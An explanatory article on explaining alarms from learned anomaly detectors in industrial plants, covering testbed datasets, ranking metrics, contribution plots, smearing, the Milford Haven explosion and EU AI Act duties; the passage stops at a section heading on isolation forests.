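# Explaining anomaly alarms from black-box models in industrial monitoring

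## What an anomaly detector reports and what it leaves out

Operators of power stations, chemical plants and water works record hundreds of signals, some once a second and some every few minutes. Many are sensor measurements, such as a tank level, a flow or a temperature. Others give the state of an actuator, a valve or pump that the control system uses to act on the process, or the command it received. Each signal is called a variable. Anomaly detection is the automatic monitoring of these variables for signs that the plant has departed from its normal behaviour. A learned model, the detector, takes in recent readings and flags patterns that look abnormal.

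An anomaly detector's flag covers the plant as a whole and does not show which variables led to it. Engineers therefore compute a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output produced afterwards without changing the model. This is usually an attribution, which gives each variable a number for how much it contributed to the output.

This kind of monitoring grew out of statistical quality control. In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart, which plots one variable against statistical limits, at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Hotelling's T² statistic combined several variables into one number in 1947, but according to Melo, Câmara and Pinto (2024), in *Data-Driven Process Monitoring and Fault Diagnosis*, plants did not widely adopt multivariate methods until the late 1980s, when computers became common, and machine learning has become more common since the 2000s. In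 *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, list finding early signs of equipment trouble in control-system data and alerting operators as one use of AI.

*Industrial Process Monitoring in the Big Data/Industry 4.0 Era* (Reis and Gins, 2017) points out that control loops hide faults by compensating for them. If a tank leaks, the controller opens the inlet valve further and keeps the level at its target. Both signals may stay within their usual ranges, but the relation between them changes. Detecting that change requires monitoring the variables together, because a limit on a single variable cannot catch it.

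### How readings become a flag

A detector takes in a stretch of recent readings, called the window. For a plant with d variables, a window of w time steps is a table of w × d numbers. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines a detector as a function that turns such a table into a single number, the anomaly score.

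Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, trained neural networks of a common type on data from industrial control systems (ICS). Their window holds 50 time steps, and from it the network predicts the next value of every variable. When the real readings arrive, the software subtracts the prediction from the reading, variable by variable, and squares the gap. The squared gap is that variable's reconstruction error, and the errors together make up the score:

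score = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (x_d − x̂_d)²

Here x₁ is the reading of the first variable and x̂₁ is the value the model predicted for it. The formula sums the errors, while Fung and colleagues average them, which only divides every score by d.

Other detectors reconstruct the readings they receive rather than forecast them. They compress the readings into a handful of numbers and restore the full set from those. The difference between the original and restored readings is called the reconstruction error. The simplest version is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which normal readings vary most. Melo and colleagues explain that engineers usually keep enough of these directions to cover 90% of the variance and drop the rest as noise. The error is small when readings follow the usual relations between variables and grows when they break those relations.

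The last component is a threshold. Fung and colleagues trained each network on 80% of the normal data, ran it on the remaining 20%, and set the threshold at the 99.95th percentile of the resulting errors, so one normal reading in 2,000 still exceeds it. On a plant that records once a second, that is about 43 seconds of false alarms a day, provided that future normal operation resembles the past. For two simpler statistical detectors, they lowered the threshold to the 99.5th percentile because the stricter one caught very few anomalies. This raises the figure to about seven minutes of false alarms a day.

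Adding up the squared gaps discards the detail about individual variables. Squaring gives large gaps extra weight, so one variable that is 4 units off contributes as much as sixteen variables that are each 1 unit off. The total therefore does not distinguish a single sensor that is far off from a mild disturbance across a whole section of the plant.

### Three gauges on one tank

To illustrate this loss, suppose three gauges, A, B and C, measure the level of one tank and should agree. Readings are in standard deviations from the average, so 0 is an average level and 3 is a very high one. In a simple model of normal behaviour, the expected value for every gauge is the mean of the three readings. (PCA with one component gives the same model when the gauges normally move together.) The score is the sum of the squared distances from that mean, and the threshold is 4.

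Suppose the tank stands at 3, but gauge A has frozen at its average. The readings are (0, 3, 3) and their mean is 2. Gauge A is 2 from the mean, and B and C are each 1 from it, so the score is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the detector flags an anomaly.

The flag is right, since something is wrong with the gauges, but the score of 6 doesn't show which ones are faulty. B and C contribute a third of it, although both work correctly. The score would also be 6 if B or C had frozen and A still worked. The readings (0, 3, 3) could also come from a tank at its average level with B and C both reading too high, in which case only A is accurate.

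The flag also does not show when the fault began. If gauge A is frozen and the tank level is h standard deviations from its average, the score is 2h²/3, which exceeds the alarm threshold of 4 only when the level is more than about 2.45 standard deviations from its average. Gauge A may have been dead for weeks before the level moved that far.

### Why the models learn from normal data only, and why they are black boxes

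A classifier trained on examples of each fault would name the fault along with the alarm, but it would need a list of the faults to expect and plenty of labelled examples of each. Plants have neither, though they collect data on normal operation every day. Fung and colleagues prefer models that learn from normal operation alone because data on attacks are rare and generalise poorly. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017), in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, add that even a real plant's records would not help much, because people can only assume when a fault or an attack took place.

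The detector contains a description of normal operation but not of any fault, so a flag means only that recent readings fit that description badly. A broken valve can cause this, but so can a legitimate change in what the plant is making. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives an example from a simulated chemical plant with two products. An even split between them and a 90-to-10 split produce distinct flow rates, reactor pressures and temperatures, though both splits are normal.

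The term "black box" needs some care here, because it does not mean that anyone is keeping the model secret. Fung and colleagues assume that the plant's operator can inspect every input, output and parameter of the detector. The box is black in the sense that the parameters do not amount to reasons a person could follow. On a plant with 51 variables, a 50-step window holds 2,550 numbers, and each of the 51 predictions can depend on all of them through layers of learned weights. (The same literature also applies the label to attribution methods: a "black-box" method only queries the detector with altered inputs, while a "white-box" method uses the detector's internal gradients.)

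A rule-based detector's alarms come with an explanation. If an engineer writes a rule that the pump must be off when the tank is empty, and the readings violate it, the violated rule is the explanation. But someone who knows the process has to write the rules, which is a lot of work on a large plant. Learned models avoid most of that work but don't provide the explanation. CISA and ASD's ACSC list lack of explainability as a risk of using AI in plants because it makes errors hard to diagnose and correct.

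### Four questions behind one alarm

An operator who sees the flag needs to know whether something is wrong, which variables drove the score, what the root cause is, and what to do about it. Much of the confusion about explanation methods comes from conflating these questions. A recorded attack helps to distinguish them. In an experiment at a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore, Goh and colleagues falsified the reading of a tank's level sensor for seven minutes, raising it to 1,100 mm. The controller responded as if there were too much water and switched on the pump that empties the tank into the next stage. The real level fell below the low mark with the pump still running. Given enough time, the attack could have drained the tank, halted the plant's output and damaged the pumps.

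The detector's flag indicates only whether something is wrong, and the threshold lets some false alarms through.

An attribution method identifies which variables drove the detector's score for the data it received. In the attack, the false level reading could well have a large error, but so could the pump and the flow downstream of it, since both really did change. The method can therefore rank the pump first and still be completely correct about what drove the score.

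The root cause is the fault or manipulation in the plant that started the event, here the forged level signal. Reis and Gins explain that a model of normal data cannot identify it alone, because such data show which variables move together but not which one drives the other. The model can point to a group of variables connected with the fault, but it cannot separate cause from consequence. Fung and colleagues make a more modest case for attributions. Each variable corresponds to a physical component, so a ranking gives operators places to start looking. This helps because finding the cause usually takes far longer than raising the alarm.

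A correct diagnosis doesn't determine what the operator should do. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, keep monitoring, diagnosis and action in separate modules for this reason. Their system uses language models to propose operator actions on a simulated chemical plant, and they tested it on 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which end in a plant stop if nobody intervenes. In four scenarios the plant loses condenser cooling, and none of the single actions they evaluated would have rescued it, even if the operator knew exactly what had failed. Vyas and Mercangöz also warn that an agent can identify the fault correctly and then recommend a step that brings on the shutdown sooner.

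### Three test beds

To test whether an explanation method identifies the right variable, researchers need events for which that variable is already known. Most get these events from the same three sources.

Goh and colleagues forged the level reading on the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a plant that purifies about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages, from raw-water intake through ultrafiltration to reverse osmosis. Its best-known data set covers 11 days in December 2015, seven of normal operation and four with attacks, and has one reading per second from each of 51 sensors and actuators. The team intercepted messages on the plant's network, replaced values in them, and logged the start, end and target of every attack. Sources differ on the number of attacks. iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, the web page of the centre that runs the plant, lists 41, Goh and colleagues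 count 36, and Fung and colleagues use 32, which contain 43 manipulations because some attacks hit several variables.

Even on a purpose-built plant, someone had to decide which data counted as normal. During the first 30 minutes of recording, staff were draining a tank, so its level changed with no water flowing in or out through the usual route. iTrust treats this as maintenance and offers a second version of the normal data without those 30 minutes.

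WADI, SWaT's companion plant, models the distribution of water to consumers. iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* describes 16 days of data from 123 sensors and actuators, with 14 days of normal operation and two days containing 15 attacks. As on SWaT, the labels record which variables the attackers manipulated. Finding those variables is harder on WADI because each alarm has more than twice as many candidates.

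The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant that turns gases into two liquid products, with 12 valves to adjust and 41 measurements to watch. Downs and Vogel (1993) published it in *A plant-wide industrial process control problem* as a test problem for control engineers. Researchers have used it as a standard benchmark for three decades, typically with 52 variables sampled every three minutes. Its original faults are 20 predefined disturbances, which according to *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) range from step changes in the composition of the feed to random variations in the reaction kinetics. Such a disturbance has a name but no single manipulated variable, so there is no definite answer to check a ranking of sensors against.

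Fung and colleagues worked around this by altering the simulator. They overwrote one chosen sensor or actuator at a time with values two, three or five standard deviations above its mean, or two below, and let the simulated chemistry and controls respond. Of 100 runs, 11 triggered a shutdown that ended the recording. The other 89 have labels of the same form as those of SWaT and WADI. These labels supply a definite variable to look for, though what they can prove is a separate problem.

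### Two ways to mark a ranking

An attribution ranks the variables from largest to smallest contribution. Two metrics measure how well this ranking matches the label.

Top-k recall is the share of the truly responsible variables that rank among the top k. If an attacker manipulates two variables and one of them ranks in the top five, top-5 recall for that attack is 0.5. Mishra and colleagues average this recall over all anomalous windows and report it for k = 3, 5 and 10, because operators inspect only the top few candidates.

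Fung and colleagues introduced AvgRank, the average position of the manipulated variable divided by the number of variables. A lower score is better. If the manipulated variable ranks fifth out of 51, the attack scores 5/51, or about 0.10. When an attack manipulates several variables at once, Fung and colleagues score each one separately.

Ranking the variables at random gives an AvgRank of about 0.5 on any large plant. Random top-5 recall is lower on larger plants, at about 10% on SWaT and 4% on WADI, so the same recall is more impressive on WADI. The best possible AvgRank is above zero, at 0.02 with 51 variables and 0.33 with the three gauges on the tank.

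Two methods with the same AvgRank can have very different top-5 recall. For example, across ten attacks on SWaT, one method might rank the manipulated variable first in nine and last, in 51st place, in the tenth. Its average position is 6, which gives an AvgRank of 0.12. A method that ranks the right variable sixth every time has the same AvgRank. But the first method's top-5 recall is 0.9 and the second's is zero, so an operator who checks five sensors per alarm would never find the manipulated variable with the second method.

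## What is at stake when an alarm cannot be traced

On a test bed, a ranking that misses the manipulated variable only lowers a score, but in a running plant it delays operators, who have little time in an emergency. The 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, shows what can happen when operators cannot tell in time which part of the plant has failed, although it came long before refineries used learned detectors.

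### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

An electrical storm disturbed the refinery that Sunday morning and started a fire in one unit. Staff shut down most of the affected plant but kept running the catalytic cracker, which turns heavy oil into petrol. Downstream of it, an outlet valve on a distillation column was shut while the control system showed it as open. Operators continued pumping liquid into a vessel whose normal outlet was closed. The liquid escaped through the pressure-relief system, overfilled a drum on the line to the flare and broke the drum's outlet pipe. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded some five hours after the storm. Twenty-six people were injured, none seriously, and the damage was about £48 million.

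Investigators from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety regulator, found that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, or one every 2.4 seconds. HSE's summary of the case, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists the excessive number of alarms among the causes, along with control-room graphics that gave no overview of the process and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down.

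Each of the 275 alarms had a label, but the operators had no account of how the alarms were related. A plant-wide anomaly detector has the opposite problem, because it raises a single alarm without indicating where to look. Attribution helps only if it gives operators a short list of places to check. Ranking all 51 variables on a plant like SWaT would again give them a long list without explaining how the variables are related.

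At Milford Haven, the valve's signal looked healthy, but it conflicted with other signals because a vessel was filling up while its outlet was supposedly open. Detectors that learn the relations between variables can in principle catch this. It is much less certain that an attribution would then have ranked the valve first, because the level and flow readings were also departing from their usual pattern.

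### How many alarms an operator can handle

The usual limits on alarm rates come from EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of engineering companies, and from two standards, the American ISA-18.2 and the international IEC 62682. The guide dates from 1999 and is now in its fourth edition (EEMUA, 2024). According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, all three documents treat a long-term average of 12 new alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage. ABB, a supplier of control systems, cites stricter targets from EEMUA 191: fewer than one alarm per ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. These limits rest largely on the experience of the companies that sat on the committees.

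IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, takes its definition of an alarm flood from the same documents. A flood begins when alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle them, for example more than ten in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. At Milford Haven the rate was about 250 in ten minutes, or 125 for each operator.

Learned detectors add to this load. If each of the 43 seconds of daily false alarms at Fung and colleagues' stricter threshold raised a separate alarm, that would make just under two an hour. Their looser threshold would make 18 an hour, which is above the limit of 12 before anything has gone wrong. (False readings tend to come in runs, so the number of separate alarms would be lower.)

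At the limit of 12 alarms an hour, an operator has about five minutes to use each explanation and respond to the alarm. If checking one sensor against its neighbours takes a minute, checking a list of five sensors leaves no time to act on the results.

### Two costs of a wrong name

A detector may correctly raise an alarm when a valve is failing, but give an explanation that names a healthy pump. Staff may then inspect the pump, or take it out of service and lose production needlessly. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a similar risk in a fictional assessment of AI for generator maintenance, in which staff might replace equipment too early. They also warn that alarm errors can cause unnecessary downtime, distract operators and lead to further mistakes.

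Meanwhile the valve keeps failing, and how long this goes on depends partly on its place in the ranking. If each check takes ten minutes, finding the faulty valve takes ten minutes if it is ranked first and an hour if it is ranked sixth. The forged level signal on SWaT lasted seven minutes, so the attack would have ended before the first check was finished.

Staff are also more likely to notice the unnecessary inspection than the missed fault. Inspecting the pump shows whether it is faulty, but does not reveal the fault in the valve. If the pump is sound, the inspection may even suggest that the alarm was false. An operator who then resets the alarm misses a fault that the detector had correctly detected, and would have done better with no explanation.

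That reaction is reasonable when most alarms are false, and they may well be. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to compare the number of false positives with the base rate of true ones. At Fung and colleagues' stricter threshold, false alarms total about 1,300 seconds a month. If the month also includes one real seven-minute fault and the detector flags all 420 seconds of it, about three quarters of the flagged seconds are still false. An attribution method will rank the variables for every flagged second, whether or not anything has broken, because some variable always has the largest score.

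### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, reserves its main duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider, the company that supplies such a system, to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and, where applicable, describe its ability to give information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. They must also be able to stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on the system, and to override or stop it.

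Whether these duties apply to an anomaly detector depends on its purpose. Annex III of the Act covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, in the Act's preamble, describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people's health and safety, but that the infrastructure can function without. It gives water-pressure monitoring as an example.

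The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the Act, tightened the definition. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for tasks such as performance optimisation or quality control does not count, unless its failure would put people in danger.

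The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation, come closest to addressing anomaly detectors. The Commission lists monitoring for situations that could directly lead to physical harm as a safety function, and its example is a system that detects abnormal behaviour in infrastructure operations. Having an operator review every flag does not change the classification. Several conditions narrow the category. The user must be an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical, and the system must not serve only cybersecurity. The same model trained on the same SWaT data could therefore be high-risk if a water company uses it to catch failing pumps, but exempt if the company uses it only to catch intruders.

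The Commission's examples do not settle whether an advisory monitor is high-risk. They list a tool that detects worn parts in need of replacement among the safety functions. But they exclude a predictive-maintenance tool for gas pipelines, because the existing safety systems keep working independently of it, and patrol robots in heating plants, because the robots can only detect problems and cannot intervene. Most anomaly detectors also only detect problems, so a supplier who sells one as an extra layer above the plant's automatic trips can plausibly argue that it is not high-risk. That argument is not plausible if the supplier sells the detector as protection.

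This part of the Act also leaves out whole industries. The Commission excludes oil refining from the gas category and nuclear energy production from the electricity category, and Annex III does not mention chemical plants. A detector at a refinery like Milford Haven would therefore be high-risk only if it were part of a product that EU safety legislation already regulates.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them, but it expressly excepts critical infrastructure. Even without that exception, it would be of little use to a control room, because it concerns what an organisation owes to an affected person.

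None of these duties applies yet. The Omnibus moved the date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* reports, six days before the first old deadline. Systems already in use when the duties begin must comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A detector that a private water company installs in early 2027 could therefore run for years without having to meet Articles 13 and 14.

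### What the rules leave open

CISA and ASD's ACSC published their guidance in December 2025 with seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The voluntary guidance covers refineries and chemical plants as well as water works. The agencies advise plants to consider whether established technology would do the job before turning to AI, and to explore interpretable models or explanation tools where possible. They call it "an open question" whether such tools are adequate for industrial control. They also want staff to be able to check an AI system's output by other means, such as a separate vibration or temperature sensor, or their own senses. This is sound advice for attributions too, because a second measurement can reveal a wrong attribution even if no one understands the detector.

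Neither the Act nor the guidance specifies how often an explanation must be right. Article 15 of the Act requires the system to have an appropriate level of accuracy without defining that level, and no article covers the accuracy of the explanation separately. A supplier could report how many faults its detector catches without reporting how often the top-ranked sensor is the faulty one.

A misleading ranking is harder to defend under Article 14 than under Article 13, where a provider might argue that it is still information relevant to explaining the output. A person who follows a wrong ranking has hardly been able to interpret the output correctly, as Article 14 expects. But this duty covers only why the detector raised the alarm, so an operator can interpret the score correctly and still not learn what caused the anomaly in the plant. In the SWaT attack, for example, a faithful attribution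 leads the operator to the pump, which is the wrong machine.

### The case for models that need no explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that high-stakes decisions should not depend on black-box models, even when their outputs are explained. She recommended interpretable models, such as short lists of rules, whose workings a person can follow.

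Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that does not match perfectly is wrong for some inputs, and the user cannot tell which. Rudin also holds that black boxes often have no accuracy advantage when the data are structured and the variables meaningful. The main example is a rule list that used only age, sex and number of past offences, yet predicted re-arrest about as well as a proprietary score that US courts use. Plant data are also structured, with meaningful variables, since each column is a temperature, a flow or a valve position.

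Some evidence from anomaly detection also supports Rudin's argument. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, in *Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2024), found that simple methods such as PCA matched or beat complex neural networks on common benchmarks. Engineers should test whether a deep network detects more than a simple model before assuming that it does.

For industrial plants, the obvious interpretable detector is a set of invariants, conditions that always hold while the plant works properly. Some are rules from the control design, like the one about the pump and the empty tank. Others are physical equations. For a tank with floor area A, the change in level Δh over a time Δt must satisfy

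A × Δh = (inflow − outflow) × Δt

In a plant that treats 19 litres a minute, as SWaT does, the whole flow would raise the level in a tank with a floor of one square metre by 19 mm a minute if the outlet were closed. If the level reading climbs 100 mm in a minute, something is wrong, because that would take more than five times the plant's throughput. The violated mass balance also narrows the search to three of the 51 signals (the level and the two flows) or a leak into or out of the tank. At Milford Haven, a rule that liquid must flow through an open valve with pressure behind it could have pointed directly to the valve.

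Writing these equations requires an engineer who knows the floor area of every tank, the route of every pipe and the behaviour of every pump, and someone must revise them whenever staff modify the plant. The equations must also hold in every legitimate mode of operation. The equation above would have raised an alarm during the maintenance at the start of the SWaT recording, when water left a tank by an unusual route. With 51 variables there are 1,275 pairs that might be related, and many relations involve more than two variables. Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019) reduced the work by mining invariants automatically from the operating records of water testbeds. An engineer still has to judge which of these invariants describe the plant and which held only by coincidence during the recording period.

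Defenders of learned detectors can reply that Rudin's comparison requires labelled outcomes, and plants seldom have enough recorded faults to show that a rule set catches as many as a neural network. Rules also cover only the relations that somebody has thought of or mined from data. The objection about faithfulness is weaker against a detector that adds up one error per variable, because those errors are exact parts of the score and ranking variables by them involves no approximation.

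An interpretable detector does not necessarily identify the faulty part either. The three-gauge model is easy to follow, yet it assigns a third of the score to the two gauges that work. Engineers who use PCA on real plants have the same problem, even though PCA is linear throughout. The tank equation shows that one of its signals is wrong or that the tank leaks, but the operator still has to find out which.

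Defenders also point out that an operator can check an attribution by inspecting the plant, whereas a judge cannot check a risk score because it predicts future behaviour. But inspection takes time, and the operators at Milford Haven had none in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. For faults that develop that fast, Rudin's argument is stronger. Engineers can often list such hazards in advance and write a rule or install an automatic trip for each. A learned detector is easier to justify for slower faults that nobody anticipated, where a wrong attribution leads to one wasted inspection before the operator checks the next candidate.

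## Ranking sensors by the detector's own errors

A detector that sums one error per variable has already computed those errors when it flags an anomaly. The attribution method that takes the least computation is therefore to sort them, largest first. This needs no second model or record of past faults, and process engineers were already doing it with PCA in the 1990s.

### Contribution plots

The engineers drew the errors as a bar chart with one bar per variable, called a contribution plot. In *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (2013), Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues described it as by far the most popular way to look for the cause of an alarm in process monitoring, because it is easy to implement and needs no data on past faults. They credited MacGregor and colleagues with bringing it into the field in the mid-1990s.

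The calculation starts from normal data, in which engineers scale every variable to an average of zero and a variance of one. The engineers run PCA on these readings and keep the first few directions as the columns of a matrix P. For a new set of readings x, the model's expected values are PPᵀx, the compression and expansion in a single step. The residual is the gap between the readings and these values:

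x̃ = x − PPᵀx = C̃x

The matrix C̃ is shorthand for the whole operation. Its entry c̃ᵢⱼ gives the amount that one unit of deviation in variable j adds to the residual of variable i. The squared prediction error, or SPE, is the sum of the squared residuals:

SPE = x̃₁² + x̃₂² + … + x̃_d²

The contribution of variable i is its own term, x̃ᵢ². In *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, Alcala and Qin trace this definition to a 1993 conference paper by Miller and colleagues.

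For the three gauges on one tank, each gauge's expected value is the mean of the three readings, so C̃ has 2/3 on its diagonal and −1/3 everywhere else. The readings (0, 3, 3) give residuals of −2, 1 and 1 and contributions of 4, 1 and 1, so gauge A, the frozen one, ranks first.

The SPE detects only broken relations between variables. If all three gauges read 8, the residuals are zero, so the SPE stays at zero even though the tank is far too full. Engineers therefore also monitor Hotelling's T², which measures how far the readings lie from average within the normal pattern and can also be split into contributions. The SPE matters more for broken sensors. Alcala and Qin simulated 2,000 faults, each in one of six sensors, and the SPE detected 78.4% of them, compared with 25.7% for T².

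### The same ranking with neural networks

An autoencoder reconstructs its input with a neural network, as PCA does with the matrix P. Like the forecasting networks of Fung and colleagues, it gives one error per variable, so the software can rank the variables by their errors.

Raw errors are not quite comparable across variables, because some variables are harder to predict than others even when nothing is wrong. Alcala and Qin warn that a fault in a variable with normally small errors can be masked by variables with normally large ones. *Hybrid deep fault detection and isolation* (2019) deals with this by dividing each variable's error by a limit, the 99.9th percentile of that variable's errors on healthy data. Suppose a flow meter's limit is 2.0 and a level sensor's is 0.1. If their errors are 1.8 and 0.5, the flow meter ranks first on raw error, but dividing by the limits gives 0.9 and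 5, so the level sensor ranks first.

### An industrial cooling system

In 2022 Holly, Heel and colleagues, in *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems*, applied error ranking to data from a working refrigeration plant. The partners were Siemens, two Austrian research institutions and Hauser, which wants to monitor the cold stores it has installed at hundreds of sites. Hauser had no systematic record of past failures to train a classifier on. The team left production use for future work.

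The recordings covered 34 signals over 18 months, each arriving at its own irregular rate. The team resampled them to one value a minute and added the month, hour and weekday, for a total of 37 inputs per minute. Each window held ten minutes, or 370 numbers, which the autoencoder compressed to 185 and then reconstructed. Because sensors were still being added during the first ten months, the team tested only on the last eight, in four blocks of 54 days, and trained on the blocks not under test. An alarm went off when the average squared error over all 370 numbers passed a threshold. The software then averaged each signal's squared error over the ten minutes and returned the signals with the largest averages.

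To link signals to causes, three maintenance experts wrote a look-up table that assigns each signal to a plant component and a type of failure, based on which sensors had usually reacted to which fault. The rest of the workflow is automatic, but someone has to write this table by hand for each kind of equipment.

The autoencoder found two prominent anomalies. In a sample from the earlier one, a signal labeled Sensor 14 accounted for 48.86% of the error and the next-highest signal for 11.94%. Sensor 14 also had the largest share in the later anomaly, at 32.22%. The look-up table assigns Sensor 14 to Component 1. In the later anomaly, five more signals from Component 1 exceeded their thresholds, and the six together accounted for about 75% of the error. Naming the component would have given an operator a much clearer answer than naming the sensor.

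It is harder to judge how well the alarms themselves matched the plant's condition. Holly and colleagues compared them with automatic labels, which marked a moment as anomalous when at least ten of the 37 signals were outside limits set mostly by experts. Against these labels, the autoencoder had a precision of 0.66, a recall of 0.49, and a combined F1 score of 0.56. The labels miss faults that show in only one or two signals, so the low score may be partly due to the labels' limitations. The autoencoder's alarms were steadier, staying on for 92% of an anomaly's duration compared with 62% for the labels, but the labels flagged anomalies earlier.

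The plant's log files confirm that the main anomaly happened, but Holly and colleagues report no repair that would confirm Component 1 as its cause. Their evidence for the ranking is that it was consistent. A consistent ranking can still be wrong, and process-monitoring researchers had explained why before anyone applied this kind of ranking to autoencoders.

### Smearing

The two working gauges on the tank together get a third of the score because gauge A's false reading changes the model's expected value. It pulls the mean down from 3 to 2, so the two accurate gauges seem to read too high. This effect is called smearing: one faulty variable's error spreads to healthy variables that the model ties to it.

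Van den Kerkhof and colleagues attribute smearing to the compression and expansion of the readings, which mixes faulty and healthy variables in every expected value. Nobody knows in advance which variables to leave out of the mixture, so some smearing is unavoidable. The same happens in an autoencoder. *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) treats smearing as a problem for every method that finds faulty sensors from residuals. It adds a term to the training objective of a recurrent network, intended to keep the variables apart, and the resulting system identified the right sensor in 83% of single faults.

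With three gauges, the faulty one still ranks first despite the smearing, because the two accurate gauges keep the expected value closer to their own readings. If there are only two gauges and they read 0 and 3, the expected value is 1.5 and each has a squared error of 2.25, so they tie. One gauge may have frozen at its average while the tank filled, or the other may read 3 too high. Both faults produce the same two readings, so no method can tell from the values alone which gauge is wrong. An operator needs a third measurement or some other knowledge of the plant, such as whether the inlet pump has been running.

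Alcala and Qin proved in 2008 that smearing can also mislead by ranking a healthy variable first, even when only one sensor is at fault and however large the fault is. Their example is a model of three variables that keeps two directions, which leaves a single check on the readings. Suppose the check is that 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ should equal zero. When a fault violates it, the model distributes the violation over the three variables in the proportions 2, 2 and 1, which become 4, 4 and 1 when squared. If variable 3 is faulty, it receives a ninth of the error and the two healthy variables receive four ninths each. The order stays the same whatever the size of the fault and whichever variable fails, so this model would name variables 1 and 2 at every alarm.

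This makes Holly and colleagues' result look less conclusive. Sensor 14 would rank first in both anomalies if Component 1 had a recurring fault, but also if the model's errors tended to be concentrated on that signal. Their look-up table partly guards against this problem, because smearing mostly occurs between variables that move together, and these often belong to the same component.

The proof is short. If variable j alone is off by an amount f, its contribution is c̃ⱼⱼ²f², while a healthy variable i receives c̃ᵢⱼ²f². The ranking is right only if c̃ⱼⱼ is at least as large as every c̃ᵢⱼ, ignoring signs. The mathematics of C̃ guarantees something weaker:

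c̃ᵢᵢ × c̃ⱼⱼ ≥ c̃ᵢⱼ²

In the example, c̃₃₃ is 1/9, c̃₁₁ is 4/9 and c̃₁₃ is 2/9. The inequality holds, but the healthy variable's entry, c̃₁₃, is twice the faulty variable's, c̃₃₃.

The same inequality suggests dividing each contribution by the variable's own diagonal entry c̃ᵢᵢ, as Alcala and Qin do. The result is the amount by which correcting that variable alone would lower the score. The faulty variable then gets c̃ⱼⱼf², and no healthy variable can get more, though one can get as much. In the example all three variables tie, as they would if one divided the errors by their healthy limits, and with two gauges the tie remains. The guarantee also holds only when a single variable is faulty and its deviation is so large that ordinary variation no longer matters.

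For faults of modest size, Alcala and Qin relied on simulation. Among the faults that the SPE detected, the classic contributions ranked the right sensor first in 78.3% of cases and the corrected ones in 90.9%. The conditions were favourable, since only one sensor failed at a time and the data followed a linear model. Even so, the classic contributions ranked a healthy sensor first in about one alarm out of five.

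### Two faults at once, and the case for looking at the raw values

Van den Kerkhof and colleagues extended the analysis to faults in two sensors at once and showed that a correct ranking is not guaranteed, with or without the repair. If the gauge readings (0, 3, 3) come from faults in B and C, for example, the error ranking puts A first, although A is the only gauge that works.

They also simulated a six-variable process with three hidden drivers, and added faults of up to four units to one or two sensors. When two sensors were faulty, the classic SPE contributions identified them in at most 7% of cases. The result also depended on how many directions the engineer kept in the model, a choice unrelated to the fault. Three was correct because the process had three hidden drivers, and models with two or four identified single faults less often. Smearing was stronger between variables that are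 correlated in the normal data.

For comparison, Van den Kerkhof and colleagues ignored the model once the alarm had gone off and ranked the variables by how many standard deviations each was from its own average. This did better than every contribution method when two sensors had failed. The contribution methods did better only for small faults in a single sensor. They advise detecting faults with all variables together and then looking for the source one variable at a time, unless the engineers can say what each of the model's directions means physically.

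The simulation suits that advice rather well, because it pushes only the faulty variables away from their usual values. A frozen sensor, however, can stay at its average while the working sensors move away from theirs. With the tank at 3, gauge A reads exactly its average, so a ranking by distance from average puts it last and ties the two working gauges for first. When a controller reacts to a fault by moving a dozen other variables, their distances from average grow too. An operator could reasonably compare both rankings and treat a disagreement as a sign that the fault lies in a relation between variables.

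Removing redundant signals before training leaves fewer healthy variables for the error to spread to, but it can also hide faults. Holly and colleagues removed highly correlated signals, mainly to cut the volume of data. In the gauge example, redundancy exposed the fault in gauge A. An engineer who kept only one of the three gauges would avoid smearing between them but couldn't tell if the remaining gauge had frozen.

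### Isolation forests, which have no errors to rank

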